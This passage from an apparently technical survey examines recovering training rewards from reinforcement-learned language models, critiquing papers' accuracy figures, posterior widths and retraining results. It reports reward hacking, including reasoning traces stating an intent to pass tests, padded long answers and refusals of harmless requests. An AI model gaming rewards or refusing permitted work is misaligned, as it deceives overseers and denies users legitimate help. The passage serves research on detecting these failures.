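Skalse and colleagues favour treating learned rewards as a training aid. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. This seems right for a refitted reward, because the policy is the useful product and the last discriminator is a by-product. Anyone who claims to have recovered the expert's intent should be able to freeze the reward, optimise it hard, and still get behaviour the expert would accept.

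### Warning signs during training

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace monitoring. Several signs appeared in the experiments above before or alongside the damage:

- The policy outscores the expert. An AUC well below 0.5, with the expert's recordings as positives, means that the policy has found something the reward values more than expert behaviour. Occasionally the policy really is better, so someone should look at its output before deciding.
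- Answer length, episode duration or another simple quantity leaves the range found in the demonstrations. This costs almost nothing to track and would have caught PARED's frozen run early.
- One kind of failure becomes more common while the success rate rises. Finding this requires counting failures by type, which hardly anyone does by default.
- The highest-scoring outputs are wrong. Reading the top 16 would have been enough to expose Robometer's problem with drawers.
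- The learned reward keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. The measure must not feed into training. For its story task, *Right in the Right Way* trained against one language model's judgements and used a different, stronger model for the final comparison.
- Behaviour swings back and forth, as story lengths did, which suggests that the policy and the discriminator are chasing each other.

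These checks should continue until training ends. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true return rises with the learned return for a long time and then suddenly collapses, so good early results give little reassurance. An AUC near 0.5 also gives little reassurance, since PARED's best run drifted away from the demonstrations while its AUC stayed near 0.5.

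## Checking recovery on language models whose training objective is known

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a more convenient expert for testing reward recovery than a human, because its developers have a record of the reward they chose, while no such record exists for a human. Researchers can recover a reward from the model's answers alone and then compare it with the one used in training.

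The model can also answer thousands of prompts, and a copy saved before training can answer the same ones, so comparing their answers shows what training changed. The exponential model of behaviour, which IRL merely assumes for people, is also better justified here. Developers usually train with the KL penalty described earlier. If training gets close to the optimum, the trained model's probability for each answer, π_E, is roughly proportional to π₀ exp(R/β), where π₀ is the original model's probability, R is the training reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

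### The training reward may not be the model's objective

Suppose developers reward a model with a classifier that detects toxic text, and the model learns only to avoid swear words, which earns almost the full reward on the training prompts. A method that recovers "avoid swear words" would describe the model correctly, but its scores would differ from the classifier's on politely worded insults. A method that returned the classifier itself would match the training objective perfectly, even though it would describe the model incorrectly.

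People disagree about how often learned objectives differ from training rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself. Gwern replied that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Their exchange prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

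*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that training a model on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make it more likely to hack its reward later. It used a form of context distillation, which trains a model on answers generated under one prompt as if they had come from another. The final answers were honest, but an analysis found that 32% of the reasoning traces behind them contained a stated intention to pass the tests. A reward that matched the labels exactly would not capture this tendency.

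### Three ways to recover the reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, against a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover the classifier's reward with maximum-margin IRL, a descendant of Ng and Russell's algorithm:

1. Freeze the original model and use its internal representation of a text, h, as the features.
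2. Define the reward as w·h + b, so that only the weights w and the constant b need training.
3. Score 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts, and adjust the weights to widen the gap between them, with a heavier penalty when a toxic text scores higher.
4. Repeat for up to 60 rounds.

In principle, the non-toxic texts come from the trained model and the toxic ones from the original. In the main experiment, both sets seem to come instead from 2,000 online comments that people had already labelled, which stand in for the output of a perfectly trained model. If so, the method had access to the answers it was supposed to infer.

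Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used text that the models really wrote. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ, and they assumed that the trained model's text is preferable with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ·Δφ)),

where Δφ is the difference in features between the two texts and α is a fixed constant. They started with a broad bell curve for each weight, centred on 0, and updated the curves with Bayes' rule. The result is a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior. They split the data into five rounds, and each round's posterior became the starting point for the next. The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

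In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from five answers to the same prompt, where the other four came from the original model. The probability that answer i came from the trained model is proportional to π_E(i)/π₀(i). By the formula above, this ratio is exp(R/β) times a constant shared by all five answers, which cancels. If training makes an answer four times as likely, its recovered reward rises by β ln 4 ≈ 1.39β. Like RARO, the method can't compare answers to different prompts.

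Beigi and colleagues ran this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained against five known reward models, using 50,000 sets of answers by default.

### Agreement with the known reward

Joselowitz and colleagues report that their recovered rewards agreed with human labels on 84.15% of comments for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Agreement with the classifier used to train the model was much lower, at 72.0% for the larger model. A recovered reward from a failed training run labeled every comment non-toxic and agreed with the classifier 64.2% of the time.

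The pattern of mistakes is more informative than either percentage. The published error analysis covers 500 test comments, half of them toxic, and its percentages imply these counts for the larger model:

| | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier used in training | 77 | 6 |
| Recovered reward | 12 | 65 |

The recovered reward repeated only about 10 of the classifier's 83 mistakes. If it had come from the behaviour of a model trained on that classifier, it should have inherited more of the classifier's blind spots. It looks more like a second toxicity detector, trained on the human labels. (The counts also put its accuracy at 84.6%, a little below the headline figure.)

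A smaller demonstration in the same paper avoids this problem. Joselowitz and colleagues trained a model to complete sentences with pleasant adjectives, then fitted a reward function to that model's outputs and the original model's toxic outputs. The recovered reward identified non-toxic completions with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the true reward was a modest 0.40.

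Bou and colleagues' reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. As a detector of toxic text, it had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. When they repeated this with models trained to be helpful, the AUC was 0.70 at both sizes. Toxicity often shows in individual words, so it is probably an unusually easy objective to recover.

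Beigi and colleagues reported the closest agreement between recovered and true rewards. Across the five known rewards, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction puts all five at 0.89 or above. The recovered and true rewards ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. They also shared about nine tenths of their top-scoring answers, the range where reward hacking tends to appear.

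It would help to know how well each recovered reward matches the other four known rewards. Reward models for chatbots tend to score the same kinds of answers highly, so a recovered reward could correlate well with all five without identifying which one was used to train the model.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested directly whether a better classifier is closer to the true reward. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. They measured the distance to the training reward with a simple version of STARC, which removes differences of scale and constant shifts. These are three of their results for a Pythia model:

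| Method | AUC | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on near-ties and wrong rankings | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures identified with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The best classifier was further from the training reward than the standard method was. Patel and colleagues describe the version without labels as the closest, but in their table the closest version is the one that used the true labels to find its failures. An auditor would not normally have those labels.

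### What the width of the posterior measures

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Joselowitz and colleagues found in practice. Eight rewards from a single run all had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.80, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength, because a user can pick the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable if the reward is meant as a training aid, but the user's choice adds no information about what the model is optimising.

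Bou and colleagues try to measure the ambiguity by the width of the posterior. They use the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For two weights with variance 1, it is 0, and halving both standard deviations lowers it to 2 ln 0.25 ≈ −2.77. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the log-determinant was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds.

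The drop is large because it is a sum over many weights. If the reward uses all 2,048 features of that model's hidden state, the average standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. The 8-billion-parameter model reached −1,285, which Bou and colleagues interpret as less ambiguity in larger models. But the larger model's reward is more ambiguous when averaged per weight, at −0.31 across its 4,096 features compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

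Bou and colleagues also suggest that a posterior that widens between rounds is a warning of conflicting data. Their own model makes this very unlikely. For a single weight, each round changes the variance roughly as follows:

1/new variance = 1/old variance + Σ α²p(1 − p)(Δφ)².

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the variance shrinks whatever the data are. Contradictory data can shrink it faster, because p(1 − p) is largest when p = 0.5. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and αΔφ = 1 in each of 100 comparisons. If all 100 favour the same side, the variance falls to about 0.24. If they split evenly, as coin tosses might, it falls to about 0.04. The variance is lower after the even split because only a weight near 0 fits those data well, whereas any large weight fits the unanimous data.

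A narrow posterior therefore means the data determine the weights, assuming the features and the formula for p are right. It doesn't show whether the true objective depends on something the features leave out. The width is still useful for comparing fits that use the same features, especially when their accuracy is similar.

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

Bou and colleagues' best evidence against relying on accuracy comes from retraining. The single-round fit scored the trained model's text higher in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for the five-round fit. But when they trained the original model on the first round's reward, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Models trained on the rewards from rounds two to five produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward.

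The improvement may come from the extra data. With exact Bayesian updating, five rounds give the same posterior as a single fit to all the data, so splitting the data does not itself remove ambiguity. Whatever the cause, pairwise accuracy did not reveal the failure.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on their recovered rewards. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

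| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None against toxicity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a failed training run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the true one. For the larger model, the match means little because the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points. The larger model also yielded the more accurate reward, which is odd because its behaviour changed so little. This again suggests that the accuracy came from the labelled comments.

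In Patel and colleagues' retraining test, the toxicity rate was about 6% with their reward, 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. The test used a different model from the one in the distance table, so it doesn't show whether the closest reward or the best classifier works better for retraining.

Beigi and colleagues included two useful comparisons that do not learn a separate reward. One imitates the trained model's answers. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts a model's probabilities so that it favours the trained model's answers over the original's. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with the expert, so 50% means it preferred neither overall.

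| Model | True reward earned | Win rate against expert |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the expert's gain in true reward, which is strong evidence that the reward is usable. But the KL divergence from the expert fell by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024, so the new model still differs from the expert in ways that neither the true reward nor GPT-4 detects. DPO did slightly better on every measure without producing a separate reward, so reproducing the expert's behaviour doesn't require a correct description of its objective.

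### Finding a known fault

An auditor usually wants to know whether something went wrong in training. Joselowitz and colleagues tested a simple case where reinforcement learning had failed and hardly changed the models' toxicity. The reward recovered from the smaller failed model classified every comment as non-toxic, and the reward from the larger one identified only 18.4% of toxic comments. Recovery exposed the failure, but comparing the toxicity of the two models' outputs would have been easier.

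Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. Using the uncertainty in the recovered reward gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier.

But the keywords were in the prompts, and nobody had trained the model to respond to them, so its objective had no fault to find. The uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance between a text's features and those of the training texts. This is almost inevitable when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the variance of the sum grows with the size of the features. A detector of unusual text that doesn't use rewards might have done just as well, and it would have been a fairer baseline than a toxicity classifier. The uncertainty is still useful as a good signal of when not to trust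 the recovered reward.

Beigi and colleagues looked for three kinds of real reward hacking: a synthetic case of over-optimisation, needlessly long answers (also the problem in PARED), and refusals of harmless requests. They split the recovered reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last layer is linear, so the total reward is a sum of contributions from these features.

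They then compared each feature's average contribution in known hacked answers with its usual contribution, and flagged features that raised the reward and were more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 in hacked answers is three standard deviations above normal and would be flagged. This gave 22 features for long answers, which a language model sorted into groups such as restatement and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for refusals.

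The flagged features' total contribution identified hacked answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with at most 0.72 for the training reward and at most 0.79 for simple rules such as answer length. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it explains and detects hacks that somebody has already noticed. The comparison didn't include a classifier trained on the same examples, which would be a natural baseline.

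The retraining experiment is more convincing. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The features therefore capture something that affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. But they are features of the separate reward network, and the researchers didn't examine whether the language model uses anything like them internally when it refuses.

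### What carries over to human experts

Most of the features that make recovery easier to check on a language model are missing when the expert is a person. Researchers can't compare a surgeon with a copy of the same surgeon from before medical school. They could use novices instead, but novices differ from experts in confidence, speed and style as well as in what they are trying to achieve. Anyone who can run a model can read its probabilities, which *Beyond Imitation* turned directly into rewards, but a person's probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of choices. No training formula guarantees that a person's choices have the exponential form.

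A known training reward also avoids a problem that arises with people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards specified by people or learned from them often mix final goals with beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a commuter who always heads for the station may appear to value the station for its own sake. An assistant that optimizes this mistaken reward will go to the station even when the trains aren't running.

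The controls carry over better. A tester can compare any recovered reward with one that ignores the input, check whether equally accurate fits produce equally good behaviour, and check whether the reward contains the expert's particular mistakes. The warning about accuracy also carries over, because accuracy failed to identify bad rewards even with plentiful data and a nearly correct behavioural model.

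Researchers can also give people a partly known objective. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which researchers asked people what they would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They told some participants to be informative, some to be kind, and some to be both. They then used a model of polite speech to infer how much weight each group gave to information and kindness, and the weights followed the instructions. Murthy and colleagues fitted the same model to language models, whose inferred weights shifted in similar directions but more sharply.

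The same design would work for demonstrations. An experimenter could ask drivers to save fuel on some trips and time on others, withhold these instructions from the learner, and check whether the recovered rewards differ accordingly. Success would show that the method can detect a goal people have been asked to pursue. It is harder to check whether the method detects drivers' own goals, because they may be unable to state them fully.
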